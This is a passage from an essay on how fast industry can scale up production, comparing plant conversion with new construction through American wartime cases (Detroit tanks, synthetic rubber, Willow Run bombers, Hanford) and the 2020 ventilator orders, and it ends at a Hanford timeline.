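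Labour then became the tightest limit for many firms. The airframe industry alone grew from 59,000 workers in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, while competing for workers with every other war industry and the draft. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster in months when more people were unemployed, as one would expect if spare workers were being used up. But unemployment was falling throughout the period, so the same pattern could reflect any shortage that worsened over time. The change is easier to see in merchant shipbuilding, where the yards had enough steel by 1944 but were held back by shortages of engines, skilled workers and managers.

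## Converting existing plants or building new ones

In 1941, many of the machine tools and skilled workers that American war plants lacked were in Detroit, making cars, so taking them over seemed the obvious way to save time. Between the wars, army planners had expected underused civilian factories to supply 90 per cent of the munitions for a large war. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of the car industry's wartime conversion, Wanek (2026) blames this optimism on the planners' limited experience of industry.

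A firm that converts a plant starts with a building that already has power, drains and a railway siding. It has workers who live nearby, managers who know how to run the place, and suppliers who may be able to switch along with it. It usually lacks machines that can make the new product accurately enough, and the floor may be too weak for the product or the roof too low. The plant also makes nothing while workers clear out the old production line and install the new one.

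A new plant avoids the problems of converting an old one because engineers can design it around the product, but the firm has to find a site, put up the building and hire a workforce. Either way, the firm usually needs new machines, so converting may save little time. If the machines take twelve months to arrive and a new building takes six, the firm can build while it waits, and already owning a building saves no time. Conversion saves the most time when construction is slow or when the old machines can make the new product.

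### The car industry before and after January 1942

The car makers did not want to convert because annual sales had climbed from two million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, and military orders meant buying machines that would be of little use after the war. In 1940 the industry used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, but only 8 per cent of its workers were on defence work.

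In April 1941 Knudsen asked the car companies to cut output by 20 per cent for six months from August. They largely agreed, partly because he measured the cut against a record year. A rival agency responsible for prices and civilian supply then announced a 50 per cent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument the government settled on 43 per cent for the year from August 1941. Knudsen's office had avoided a deep cut because it feared mass unemployment before the defence work was ready. The fear was reasonable, since car plants could not start making tanks until the tools arrived. But the car makers used the months of warning to build as many cars as they could, and the steel mills hurried to supply them while defence plants ran short of steel.

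Early estimates of how much of the car industry's capacity could convert ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the industry's own at the low end. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later testified that the car makers had supplied inaccurate figures. A Senate committee under Harry Truman noted that the companies changed their minds only after government orders had made car production impossible. Wanek found no direct evidence that they had misled anyone on purpose, but they had an obvious reason to guess low. Anyone estimating today how much of an industry could switch products should probably discount figures from firms that would rather not switch.

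At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board ordered car companies to stop making cars once they had built that month's quota. The industry's defence work grew by 46 per cent in the next two months and made up about 95 per cent of its activity by July. The change was very fast, but the companies had been signing military contracts and ordering tools since 1940. By October 1941 they planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 per cent in converted ones.

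### What carried over

Whether car companies converted existing plants or built new ones depended heavily on the product. They made trucks and jeeps largely in their existing plants because these vehicles resemble cars. They also used those plants to make parts for tanks and aircraft. Assembling a whole tank or bomber took a much larger and stronger building than most car companies had, which is one reason Ford built its bomber plant on a new site at Willow Run.

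Aircraft engines fell in between. Ford already made engines by the million, and when its engineers visited the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney, they thought the job looked easy and the precision excessive, but they changed their minds after studying the engines. A Ford V8 of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower and weighed nearly seven pounds per horsepower. An aircraft engine produced between 1,000 and 2,000 horsepower, weighed one or two pounds per horsepower, and often ran at full power, which a car engine almost never does. Parts so light and so heavily stressed needed far more machining, to much finer tolerances. Ford found that its existing tools could meet only about 10 per cent of the new plant's needs. According to Wanek, it had to design 8,128 new machine tools for aircraft engines.

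Ford's low percentage is consistent with the earlier figure that the car industry had put about two-thirds of its machine tools on war work by June 1942. Ford's figure is the share of a new engine plant's needs that its old tools could meet, whereas the two-thirds is the share of the industry's old tools that found some military use, often in making trucks or simple parts. An industry can reuse most of its machines and still have to buy nearly all the tools for its hardest new product.

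Those purchases could take years to arrive. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 machine tools for its aircraft engine plant in Chicago and still had only three-quarters of them in late 1943. The car industry nevertheless made about 56 per cent of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines that America built during the war. Its engineers knew how to break a complicated product into simple operations and design a tool for each one, a skill they could use in new buildings as well as old ones.

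Converted firms also had to learn new work. Field (2026) reports in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945, mainly because firms switched from products they knew well to unfamiliar ones. Aircraft production was an exception, with output per worker nearly tripling over roughly the same years, so a forecaster who looks only at aircraft will underestimate the productivity lost in conversion.

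### Chrysler's tank plant at Detroit

The tank programme is a good test of building new plants because America had almost no tank industry. The army built 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, all with hand tools. In 1940 it turned first to locomotive builders, who were used to working with heavy steel. Knudsen doubted that firms set up to make a few specialised machines at a time could make thousands of tanks, so he asked Chrysler to make them.

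Chrysler had idle space but wanted a separate plant for tanks, partly because they needed a different layout from cars and many more machine tools. Bos and Talbot (2001), in *Enough and On Time*, a history of the plant, add that the company preferred to keep its spare room for future cars and did not want to own a useless tank factory after the war. Under the contract, the government paid $21 million to build and equip the plant, and Chrysler ran it and sold the tanks to the army for $33,500 each.

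Chrysler's engineers first saw a tank at the army's arsenal in Rock Island, Illinois. They took the blueprints back to Detroit and built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. The army then decided this tank was obsolete and replaced it with the larger M3, so the engineers worked out how to make the M3 while the plant was going up on a hundred acres of farmland. They began moving in machinery before the last wall was finished, and for several weeks a steam locomotive heated the building because its own power plant wasn't ready.

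The table below combines the dates in Bos and Talbot with the monthly output listed on *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two*, a website by the amateur historian Jackson. The two sources agree well. Jackson's figures add up to 494 tanks by the end of November 1941, and Bos and Talbot say the plant shipped its 500th in early December.

| Detroit tank plant | Date | Months from contract |
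|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | 15 August 1940 | 0 |
| Work on the site began | 11 September 1940 | 1 |
| First machinery moved in | Late January 1941 | 5 |
| Pilot tank drove | 11 April 1941 | 8 |
| First 7 production tanks | July 1941 | 11 |
| 235 tanks in a month | December 1941 | 16 |
| 457 tanks in a month | June 1942 | 22 |
| Record of 907 tanks in a month | December 1942 | 28 |

Using an existing building would have saved Chrysler at most the four and a half months between starting work on the site and moving in the first machines. It would probably have saved much less, because in those months the engineers were still developing the M3 tank and choosing more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures.

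The Detroit plant drove its pilot tank 7 months after work on the site began, while new aircraft plants took an average of 18 months to produce their first acceptable plane. Detroit reached its record output after 27 months, and the average aircraft plant reached full operation after 31. The comparison is rough, since Detroit's record followed an extension begun in March 1942 and a tank is simpler to assemble than a bomber. Still, quick construction brought forward the first unit much more than it did peak output.

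The Detroit plant also relied on conversion. It became a final assembly plant for parts from more than 700 suppliers, many of which had made other things before the war. Without converted industry around it, a greenfield plant would have had to make far more of its own parts.

Across the country, tank output rose from about 4,050 in 1941 to 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. By then the car and locomotive firms were running sixteen tank plants that could make 7,705 tanks a month. But the army had cut its requirements and output peaked at about 4,000 a month, so the government had paid for nearly twice the capacity it used. Four of the sixteen plants closed by the end of 1943.

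### Synthetic rubber: almost nothing to convert

In early 1942 Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia, which had supplied 97 per cent of America's rubber. The main substitute was GR-S, short for "government rubber, styrene", made from three parts butadiene, a gas, and one part styrene. Chemical firms already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there were no existing butadiene plants to take over.

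The government had plenty of warning. Standard Oil of New Jersey had drawn up a programme by November 1940, but Jesse Jones of the RFC cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on expensive plants. After protests, he offered to pay for small trial plants for the final stage, in which the two ingredients combine, but offered no money for butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant.

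Construction went quickly once it started. The largest of the government's rubber plants was built on a former airfield at Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide made the butadiene and styrene and the U.S. Rubber Company turned them into rubber. West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Synthetic Rubber* gives the construction times for each part.

| Part of the Institute plant | Construction began | Production began | Months |
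|---|---|---|---|
| First butadiene unit | April 1942 | January 1943 | Under 10 |
| Styrene units | July 1942 | April 1943 | 9 |
| Rubber units | August 1942 | March 1943 | 7 |

At the peak, nearly 7,000 people were building the complex, in twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. The complex shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943, less than a year after construction began. But the government had authorised the butadiene plant in August 1941, so the lead time from the decision was about nineteen months, including eight months before construction began.

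National output followed a similar pattern. PSLC, an educational website on polymers, gives 3,721 tons of GR-S in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew by a factor of 49 in 1943, 3.7 in 1944 and 1.1 in 1945. The factor of 49 is not very informative, because the 1942 base was close to zero. Some small plants were already working that year, and Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* dates the programme's first butadiene and rubber to May 1942. In 1943, the first full year after the United States committed itself to a large programme, factories made less than half of the 400,000 tons that Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee had counted on.

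The shortfall came mostly from the choice of process. Standard Oil planned to make butadiene from petroleum, which would be cheaper in the long run but needed complicated plants and an untested process. Butadiene can also be made from alcohol, in simpler plants that need less equipment. Under pressure from farm-state senators, who wanted a use for surplus grain, the War Production Board expanded the alcohol side of the programme in 1942. According to Field, the three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and produced less than their rated capacity. By the end of June 1944 the alcohol plants had made about three-quarters of all the butadiene.

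Conversion helped even here. In January 1942 the Board ordered whiskey distillers to switch 60 per cent of their capacity to industrial alcohol, and the country had large stocks of grain left over from the Depression. The plants that used the alcohol were newly built, but distillers could supply them almost at once. The petroleum plants competed for boilers, valves, heat exchangers and some refinery gases with refineries that were expanding to make aviation fuel.

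The programme also had help that a normal chemical industry would lack. Companies, universities and the government shared patents, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants. Even so, the output of 1944 did not end the shortage. Nearly all rubber goods needed some natural rubber mixed with the synthetic, and the mixture took up to a third more labour to process. From January to August 1944, mixing-mill capacity limited production, and natural rubber was close to running out.

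Field argues that stockpiling natural rubber before the war would have been better than either converting plants or building new ones. Suppliers in Southeast Asia had spare capacity, and another $600 million of natural rubber would have matched the wartime output of the synthetic plants. Field puts the cost at $780 million including storage, compared with more than $2 billion to build and run the synthetic industry. This estimate assumes that the extra rubber could have been bought and shipped without much effect on its price, and it leaves out the value of the synthetic industry after the war. But a stockpile can be used immediately, so for a product that keeps for years, it may be the quickest emergency capacity a government can buy.

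### Ventilators in 2020

The fastest conversions in this comparison were also among the smallest. In March 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients, General Motors teamed up with Ventec, a small manufacturer that had been making a couple of hundred a month. GM set up production at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and the first machines reached hospitals on 17 April, about four weeks after the companies announced their partnership. The government ordered 30,000 ventilators for $489 million, and the companies finished the order by the end of August.

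Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which had licensed a simple ventilator from Airon, a Florida company. The ventilator ran on compressed air and needed no electricity. Ford began making it in late April at a car parts plant in Rawsonville, Michigan, under a $336 million contract for 50,000 ventilators. The contract called for all of them by mid-July, but Ford finished around the end of August.

Both firms made an existing design with only modest changes, so they only had to develop a production line. The work was mostly assembly and testing at benches, which needs clean floor space and careful workers far more than it needs giant presses. Converting a car plant to make a new ventilator of the firm's own design would have taken much longer.

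Four weeks was still too slow for the first emergency. Hospital admissions in New York, the worst-hit city, peaked in the second week of April, before GM had delivered any ventilators, and its contract required only 6,132 by 1 June. Doctors were also learning to treat many patients without a ventilator. Much of the output went into the national stockpile, which had some value because a larger wave of the disease came the following winter, but hospitals did not use it all. Officials could not have known this in March, and ordering too many was probably the right decision. For forecasting, the order is evidence of how quickly car firms can make tens of thousands of a simple, proven product, but it is little evidence about harder products or larger numbers.

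### How long the same choices take now

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual modern example of a fast greenfield plant. Denain and Rivière put the time from groundbreaking to trial car production at eight months. Tesla's figure of 168 days for construction counts working days, so it is also about eight months. The first customers outside the company received cars in January 2020, a year after groundbreaking. Tesla was copying a car it already made in California, which removed most of the design work and much of the process work.

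As an example of conversion, Denain and Rivière cite Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say moved from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. That figure is better read as a schedule, because Ford stopped making petrol cars there only in December 2025, four months before their study appeared, and promised the first electric pickups for 2027. This conversion is also easier than most, since the plant will still make road vehicles.

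Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries and usually ten to twelve months in China, or six to nine if cost is no constraint. They estimate that fully refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. By these figures, conversion could save a Western firm more than a year but a Chinese firm almost no time.

The Detroit tank plant went from bare farmland to a pilot tank in seven months, through a winter, which is within the range for modern Chinese plants. This suggests that much of the delay in Western countries today comes from permits, hiring and queues for equipment, and that a government with wartime powers could remove some of it. It is hard to say how much, because modern production lines contain far more precision equipment than a 1941 tank plant did, and that equipment takes time to obtain.

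Conversion also cannot sustain very fast growth, because a country can convert its car plants only once, and it loses their car production. Todd estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, but that would be a one-time increase. After that, output can keep doubling only if the country keeps building new plants, so the time it takes to build a greenfield plant limits the growth rate.

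| Condition | Choice it favours | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The new product resembles the old one | Conversion | Trucks and jeeps in car plants |
| The design is proven and the work is mostly bench assembly | Conversion | Ventilators in 2020 |
| New construction is slow | Conversion | American car plants today |
| An old industry can supply a raw material or parts | Conversion of the suppliers, even if the main plant is new | Whiskey distilleries for rubber, parts makers for tanks |
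| The product needs a stronger building or a different layout | Greenfield | Tanks at Detroit |
| No existing plant makes anything similar | Greenfield | Butadiene |
| Machines take longer to arrive than a building takes to go up | Greenfield, since an old building saves little time | Chrysler's aircraft engines in Chicago |
| Output must keep growing after existing plants are full | Greenfield | Repeated doublings of robot production |

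## Freezing the design and tooling up: the Willow Run bomber plant

A firm converting a plant or building a new one has to decide how specialised its tools should be. A worker with a hand drill, a rivet gun and an adjustable clamp can build one version of a wing one day and a slightly different one the next. The work is slow and takes skill, but the design is easy to change. A special tool, such as a fixture that grips one particular wing section while a machine drills all its holes, lets a new recruit do the same job in a fraction of the time. But engineers may need a year to design, build and correct the tool, and it becomes scrap if the wing changes shape.

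Suppose a special tool takes F hours to make and saves s hours on each aircraft. It repays the labour that went into it after

N = F / s

aircraft. A tool that took 5,000 hours to make and saves 10 hours an aircraft breaks even at the 500th. If the army changes the part after 300 aircraft, the firm has lost 2,000 hours and has to make another tool. Heavy tooling is therefore a bet that the run will be long and the design will hold still. In an emergency it also costs calendar time, because few aircraft can leave the line until most of the tools are ready.

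Car makers could safely tool up for one design because they kept a model unchanged for at least a year. Aircraft makers asked the government for similarly stable designs, and according to *The Production Record* the Air Corps seriously considered building its expansion around a few proven models. It gave up the idea because the planes had to fight in deserts, in the Arctic and over the sea, and combat units kept asking for more armour, guns, fuel or radio equipment. Flight tests of the B-29 led to 900 design changes before large-scale production began.

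### Ford's promise of a bomber an hour

The B-24 Liberator was a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego, and the army wanted far more of them than Consolidated could build. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* describes a plan from autumn 1940 under which Ford would make kits of parts for 100 bombers a month. A new Consolidated plant at Fort Worth and a new Douglas plant at Tulsa would assemble them. In the spring of 1941 the army raised the target to 350 a month, of which Ford would make 150 as kits and 200 as complete aircraft.

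Ford had pushed for the larger role. Charles Sorensen, its head of production, had gone to San Diego and found Consolidated finishing its bombers outdoors on a steel frame. The frame warped in the sun, so no two planes came out quite alike, and parts made to car-industry precision would not have fitted them. That night at his hotel, Sorensen sketched a plant that would build whole B-24s on a moving line, one every hour.

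Aircraft makers thought this absurd. "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight," said Dutch Kindelberger, the president of North American Aviation. Assembly Magazine puts a B-24 at 450,000 parts, compared with 15,000 for a car of the time, and reports that sceptics expected repeated design changes to disrupt the line and make expensive tools useless.

Workers began clearing trees at Willow Run, a stretch of Ford-owned farmland west of Detroit, on 28 March 1941, according to RallyPoint, a network for military personnel and veterans. Contractors put up the main building in sections and sealed off finished ones with plywood. Workers were making parts in some of them by September, about six months after clearing began. The first complete bomber appeared a year later, in September 1942.

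Toolmaking took up much of that year. According to an article held by the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night, seven days a week, designing the critical tools. The tools included more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as Ford would have needed for eight or nine changes of car model.

### Why the bombers came late

Ford first needed a complete and consistent set of drawings. Drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the B-24, and many contradicted one another. Consolidated's engineers laid out the plane's curved surfaces at full size on loft boards, and when a board and a drawing disagreed, skilled workers resolved the difference as they built. Ford couldn't do that, because a die reproduces any error in the drawing thousands of times. It redid all 7,500 drawings as more than 20,000 that people new to aircraft could follow. Johnstone (2022), in *Second Source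 Manufacturing*, a study of wartime bomber plants, says 30,000 were redone, probably using a broader count. Consolidated wasn't unusually careless. When Ford later sent drawings to North American's new plant at Dallas, North American found them inadequate and redrew them all.

Aircraft firms shaped aluminium with soft metal dies, but Ford used hard steel ones, as it did for car bodies, and these scarred the sheets. Its engineers also had to learn that they could not make a part fit by enlarging a hole, as they did with car fenders, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Irving Holley's official history *Buying Aircraft*, quoted in a discussion on the WW2Aircraft forum, says that Ford made 29,000 dies, used no more than 15,000 and had to rework about 2,400. Johnstone, who also draws on Holley, reports that Ford built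 21,000 jigs and fixtures and used 11,000. So Ford wasted nearly half of both because of errors in the drawings and design changes that made the tools obsolete.

Those changes kept coming, and each one meant altering the line. Critics called the plant "Will It Run". Senator Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943, and was unimpressed by Ford's explanation about design changes. The version Ford had tooled up for was out of date by the time the first bombers were finished, and most of them went to training units. Contributors to the forum discussion date the plant's first combat-ready aircraft to July 1943 and say about 800 unsuitable ones came before it, a figure that seems to include kits.

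Ford also struggled to keep workers. In one month it hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. Many went into the armed forces. Others quit because of the commute, since the plant was 35 miles from Detroit with no streetcar line, and the government was rationing petrol and tyres. Henry Ford at first refused to hire women, who eventually made up about 35 per cent of the staff.

Housing came late. The government opened the first dormitory in February 1943, five months after the first bomber, and finished 2,500 family homes between June and December of that year. At the government's request, Ford moved much of the parts-making to its other factories and to suppliers, which reduced the need for workers at Willow Run.

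Drawings, dies and design changes probably caused most of the wait for a usable bomber, because a full workforce would have had little to do without tools. The labour and housing shortages mattered more during 1943, when the tools were working but output was still low. That September the army's procurement command suggested that the government take over the plant.

### What Willow Run produced, month by month

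*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford, the Dearborn museum that holds the company's records, has the best series of early figures. The table combines them with History of War's figure of 1,315 complete aircraft built at the plant by the end of 1943.

| Period | Output | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 1942 | 56 in all | Complete aircraft |
| January 1943 | 37 | Complete aircraft, possibly with some kits |
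| February 1943 | 70 | The same |
| March 1943 | 96 | The same |
| April 1943 | 146 | The same |
| May to December 1943 | About 114 a month | Complete aircraft |
| April 1944 | 453 | Probably includes kits |
| August 1944 | 428 | Complete aircraft |
| January 1944 to June 1945 | About 300 a month | Complete aircraft |

Monthly output quadrupled between January and April 1943, but the average for the rest of the year was below April's figure. If the spring figures do not include kits, the likely reason is the switch that summer to the B-24H, a new version with a nose gun turret and many structural changes. A plant full of special tools would be expected to lose output during such a switch.

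Ford received its go-ahead in December 1940, so its lead time was 21 months to the first complete bomber, or 31 months if the first acceptable unit must be fit for combat. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* dates the rate of one aircraft every 63 minutes to March 1944, which makes the time to rate 39 months. Scott Alexander's "three years" is therefore slightly too short. From the start of construction, the plant took about 18 months to deliver its first bomber, the same as the official average for new aircraft assembly plants, and 36 months to reach its full rate, compared with an average of 31.

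The famous rate of one bomber an hour counts only working hours. The museum calculates that in April 1944 the plant made 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, running two nine-hour shifts six days a week. Over all the hours in the month, that is one every 95 minutes. Johnstone takes the original promise to mean more than 700 a month, which would have required work round the clock, and Ford never came close to that output.

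Accounts of the peak month also differ. History of War gives a peak of 428 in August 1944. If that was the record for complete aircraft, the April figure of 453 must include something else, most likely kits. B-24 Australia's *The Manufacturing of the B-24 Bomber* quotes a claim that the plant made 650 in a month, but 650 was a target Ford was still working towards when the government cut its orders.

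The same confusion affects the totals. Willow Run made 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits, each with about 80 per cent of the parts for a bomber, and the usual total of 8,685 includes both. Ford also counted kits when it celebrated its 6,000th B-24 on 9 September 1944. It had finished only 1,315 complete aircraft by the start of that year, so without kits it would have needed about 560 a month, far more than it made in its best month. Adding the kits also counts some aircraft twice, because the plants at Fort Worth and Tulsa included the aircraft they assembled from them in their own output. The figures for all five plants in Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945* add up to its overall total of 19,256 only if the kits are left out.

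### Ford against the other B-24 plants

Five plants built the same bomber, which makes the B-24 a rare test of different ways to start up. Johnstone compared them using monthly wartime records of labour hours per pound of airframe, and also measured how much of San Diego's experience each new plant had failed to inherit. This measure, which he calls learning loss, is

loss = (h_new − h_lead) / (h_first − h_lead)

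where h_new is the new plant's initial labour per pound, h_lead is San Diego's at that moment, and h_first is San Diego's for its own first aircraft. A plant that starts out as efficient as San Diego has become scores zero, and one that starts where San Diego originally did scores 100 per cent. When Ford began, San Diego's fitted curve had fallen from 20.1 hours a pound to about 1.9. Ford's first batch took 21.25, so its loss was 106 per cent.

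The last two columns come from a Harvard study, *Problems of Accelerating Aircraft Production during World War II*, as quoted in the forum discussion. They appear to measure time from each plant's go-ahead, since 35 months after December 1940 is November 1943, when Willow Run finished its 1,000th bomber.

| Plant and operator | Learning loss | Best hours per pound | Months to 5th aircraft | Months to 1,000th |
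|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, Consolidated | None (lead plant) | 0.47 | 19 | 29 |
| Fort Worth, Consolidated | 3% | 0.52 | 18 | 36 |
| Dallas, North American | 54% | 0.64 | 18 | 34 |
| Tulsa, Douglas | 47% | 0.54 | 23 | 43 |
| Willow Run, Ford | 106% | 0.16 | 23 | 35 |

Johnstone argues that Fort Worth did well because Consolidated sent managers and engineers there from San Diego. Fort Worth also began by assembling kits from San Diego, which may have helped it avoid some early mistakes. Tulsa depended on Ford's kits, so Ford's delay partly delayed Tulsa too. Ford had discarded Consolidated's methods, including their drawbacks, and started from scratch, yet it reached its 1,000th bomber about as soon as Fort Worth or Dallas. The comparison slightly favors Ford, since the army had asked the other two for far fewer aircraft.

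The B-17 bomber shows how much of the loss was avoidable. Boeing designed it, and Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, also built it. Unlike the B-24, the B-17 had a joint committee of the three firms and the government, which from May 1941 shared drawings, schedules, materials and improvements, including those from the newer plants. Learning loss was 12 per cent at Douglas and 2 per cent at Vega.

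Johnstone found an average loss of 36 per cent across nine second-source plants for the B-17, B-24 and B-29, though three of the nine eventually used less labour per pound than the original plant. Six modern aerospace components that moved to a second site lost 38 per cent on average, even though staff at the first site worked hard to pass on what they knew. A forecast in which firms copy a working factory many times should allow for some loss at each copy, though software-controlled machines might well reduce it.

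Ford's best figure, 0.16 hours a pound, is about a third of San Diego's. Johnstone's records credit Willow Run with 8,233 aircraft, which must include many kits, and kits left the plant before final assembly. The gap may therefore be somewhat exaggerated, but the way aircraft were counted can't explain all of it. At San Diego, workers built each centre wing section in a temporary jig. Ford made a permanent one and moved the wings in and out by crane. The Henry Ford puts the labour at 250 hours with the old method and one hour with the new, presumably for the set-up alone. Over 6,792 aircraft, the permanent jig would have saved about 1.7 million hours.

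### Whether the tooling paid off in time

Willow Run's tooling paid off financially because the plant built so many aircraft. Johnstone estimates that the tooling cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion in today's dollars. Spread over 8,685 aircraft and kits, that is $115,000 to $173,000 each, or 3 to 5 per cent of the average price of a B-24, which was about $3.4 million in 2021 dollars. If the war had ended at the close of 1943, the tooling cost per complete aircraft would have been between a fifth and a third of the aircraft's price.

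The army's decisions also suggest that it valued the result. Monthly output of heavy bombers, excluding the larger B-29, fell from about 1,260 in 1944 to 525 in the first eight months of 1945, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*. As orders shrank, the army closed three of the five B-24 lines and kept San Diego and Willow Run.

Willow Run looks much less successful when judged by timing. Consolidated began making combat-ready B-24s in large numbers in January 1942, 18 months after its go-ahead, while Ford took 31 months. Ford's labour per aircraft did not match that of Consolidated's San Diego plant until about January 1944, and its monthly output did not pass that of San Diego or Boeing's Seattle plant until March. About four-fifths of Ford's complete bombers came after the end of 1943, and many arrived too late to matter. According to an estimate in the forum discussion, some 2,500 B-24s,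 from all plants, went straight from the factory into storage.

Consolidated had designed the plane and already had people who could build it, so Ford could not have matched its lead time by copying its methods. Dallas, a fairer comparison, used more conventional methods and took 18 months to reach its fifth aircraft, against Ford's 23, but it was working from 1942 onwards and could learn from another firm's mistakes. Lighter tooling might have given Ford its first useful bombers several months earlier, but with a much lower peak in 1944, when workers were scarce. The army could not know in 1941 how long the war would last, so it was sensible to build both kinds of plant.

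### Modification centres

The army still needed design changes, and from 1942 it made many of them outside the factory. The idea came from Britain, where General George Brett saw in 1941 how much the British had to alter American planes after delivery. The Air Corps decided to do the same at home. A factory would build a semi-frozen design at full speed, and crews would fly the finished aircraft to a modification centre, where mechanics added the latest equipment.

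Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* explains that manufacturers also grouped aircraft into blocks of perhaps 25 identical planes, with documents recording what each block carried. Larger blocks let the line run faster but delayed design changes longer.

The first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Aircraft makers were too busy to run the centres, so the army turned to the airlines, which had maintenance shops. Mid-Continent Airlines altered the B-25s that bombed Tokyo that April. Twelve centres were working by July, and 28 operated at one time or another. The government spent $100 million on 21 of them.

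Modifying finished aircraft was very inefficient. Mechanics had to open up the plane, often outdoors with a tarpaulin over the cockpit, and could spend hundreds of hours fitting a part that would have taken minutes on the assembly line. They spent 8,000 hours changing one plane that had taken the factory only 9,000 hours to build.

Estimates of the labour spent on modifications range from 25 to 50 per cent of all labour on military aircraft, which looks too high for the whole programme. The modification centres employed just over 45,000 people at their peak, about 5 per cent of the 939,000 in the airframe industry in 1943. Even if the army's depots at home did as much of this work as the centres, and two depots in Europe with 28,000 men did only this work, the share would be about an eighth. A quarter or more is believable for heavy bombers, which needed the most changes.

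*The Production Record* defends the system, arguing that before 1944 the army could have reduced the burden only by accepting long delays in production. This is probably right for a plant like Willow Run, where each change disturbed thousands of tools. In the summer of 1944, once output was safely ahead of need, the army and the makers of the B-24 and several other aircraft agreed to go back to making changes on the assembly line.

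But the modification centres also mean that wartime output figures overstate how many bombers were ready for use, because the army counted a bomber as produced when it left the factory. On 1 January 1945, more than 900 B-24s were in storage waiting for modification, more than Willow Run made in its best two months.

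## Building the plant before the process works: Hanford and Oak Ridge

Ford tooled up for a bomber that Consolidated was already building, so the product worked even though its design changed often. By contrast, the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to make an atomic bomb, built its factories at Hanford, in Washington State, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, while scientists were still working out the processes inside them. One of the largest factories went ahead before its process had produced any samples.

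Concurrency saves time because construction overlaps with research. Suppose scientists need eighteen months to finish developing a process and contractors need twelve to build the plant. If the contractors wait for the scientists to finish, the project takes thirty months. If they start in month six, it takes eighteen. The risk is that the scientists change the process in month fifteen and the contractors have to rip out the pipes or abandon the building.

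Whether to take that gamble depends on what a month is worth. Starting early pays, roughly, when

(1 − q) × S × V > q × K

where q is the chance that the research makes the plant useless, S is the number of months saved if it doesn't, V is the value of having the product a month sooner, and K is the cost of the plant. For a $400 million plant with an even chance of being useless and twelve months to save, V has to exceed $33 million. American factories made that much in munitions about every five hours in 1943, so a government at war can accept odds that would ruin a company. (Vaccine makers took a similar gamble in 2020, when they made doses before the trials had finished.) The formula leaves out one common result, a plant that is neither useless nor right and needs months of repair.

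### Going ahead without a pilot plant

The project needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. Nobody had made a useful quantity of either. In the autumn of 1942 scientists were studying four methods. According to an official history, the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), the committee in charge dropped one on 12 November and took the other three, two for uranium and one for plutonium, straight to full scale, skipping pilot plants, the small working versions in which chemical firms normally find their mistakes.

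General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant. DuPont's managers replied that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work. They thought mass production could start by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. On 1 December 1942 Groves told the company to start design and construction anyway. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day, and President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

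Because DuPont had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, it asked only for its costs plus one dollar. The government therefore carried practically all the financial risk and could decide how much to take. In October, when the Chicago scientists were hesitating between reactor designs, Groves had already given them a week to decide. He told them that a wrong decision was better than none and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out, because time was worth more than money.

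### Hanford, from an empty site to a finished reactor

Oak Ridge lacked the space and electricity for DuPont's full-scale plutonium plant and was uncomfortably close to Knoxville, so in mid-December 1942 Colonel Franklin Matthias and two DuPont engineers went west to look for another site. They viewed six and chose Hanford, a thinly settled stretch of the Columbia River with plenty of cold water and hydroelectric power. Many landowners took the army to court over its offers, and Matthias settled with them to save time.

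DuPont chose the reactor's cooling system only in late February 1943, after Groves had accepted the site. Its engineers had preferred helium but reluctantly agreed to the Chicago scientists' water-cooled design.

| Step at Hanford | Date | Months from go-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Groves told DuPont to begin | 1 December 1942 | 0 |
| Matthias opened an office at the site | 22 February 1943 | 3 |
| DuPont broke ground for the first reactor's water plant | 27 August 1943 | 9 |
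| Work began on the reactor itself | February 1944 | 14 |
| Fermi loaded the first fuel | 13 September 1944 | 21 |
| The reactor started, then stopped | 27 and 28 September 1944 | 22 |
| Operators removed the first irradiated fuel | 25 December 1944 | 25 |
| Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, received its first plutonium | 2 February 1945 | 26 |

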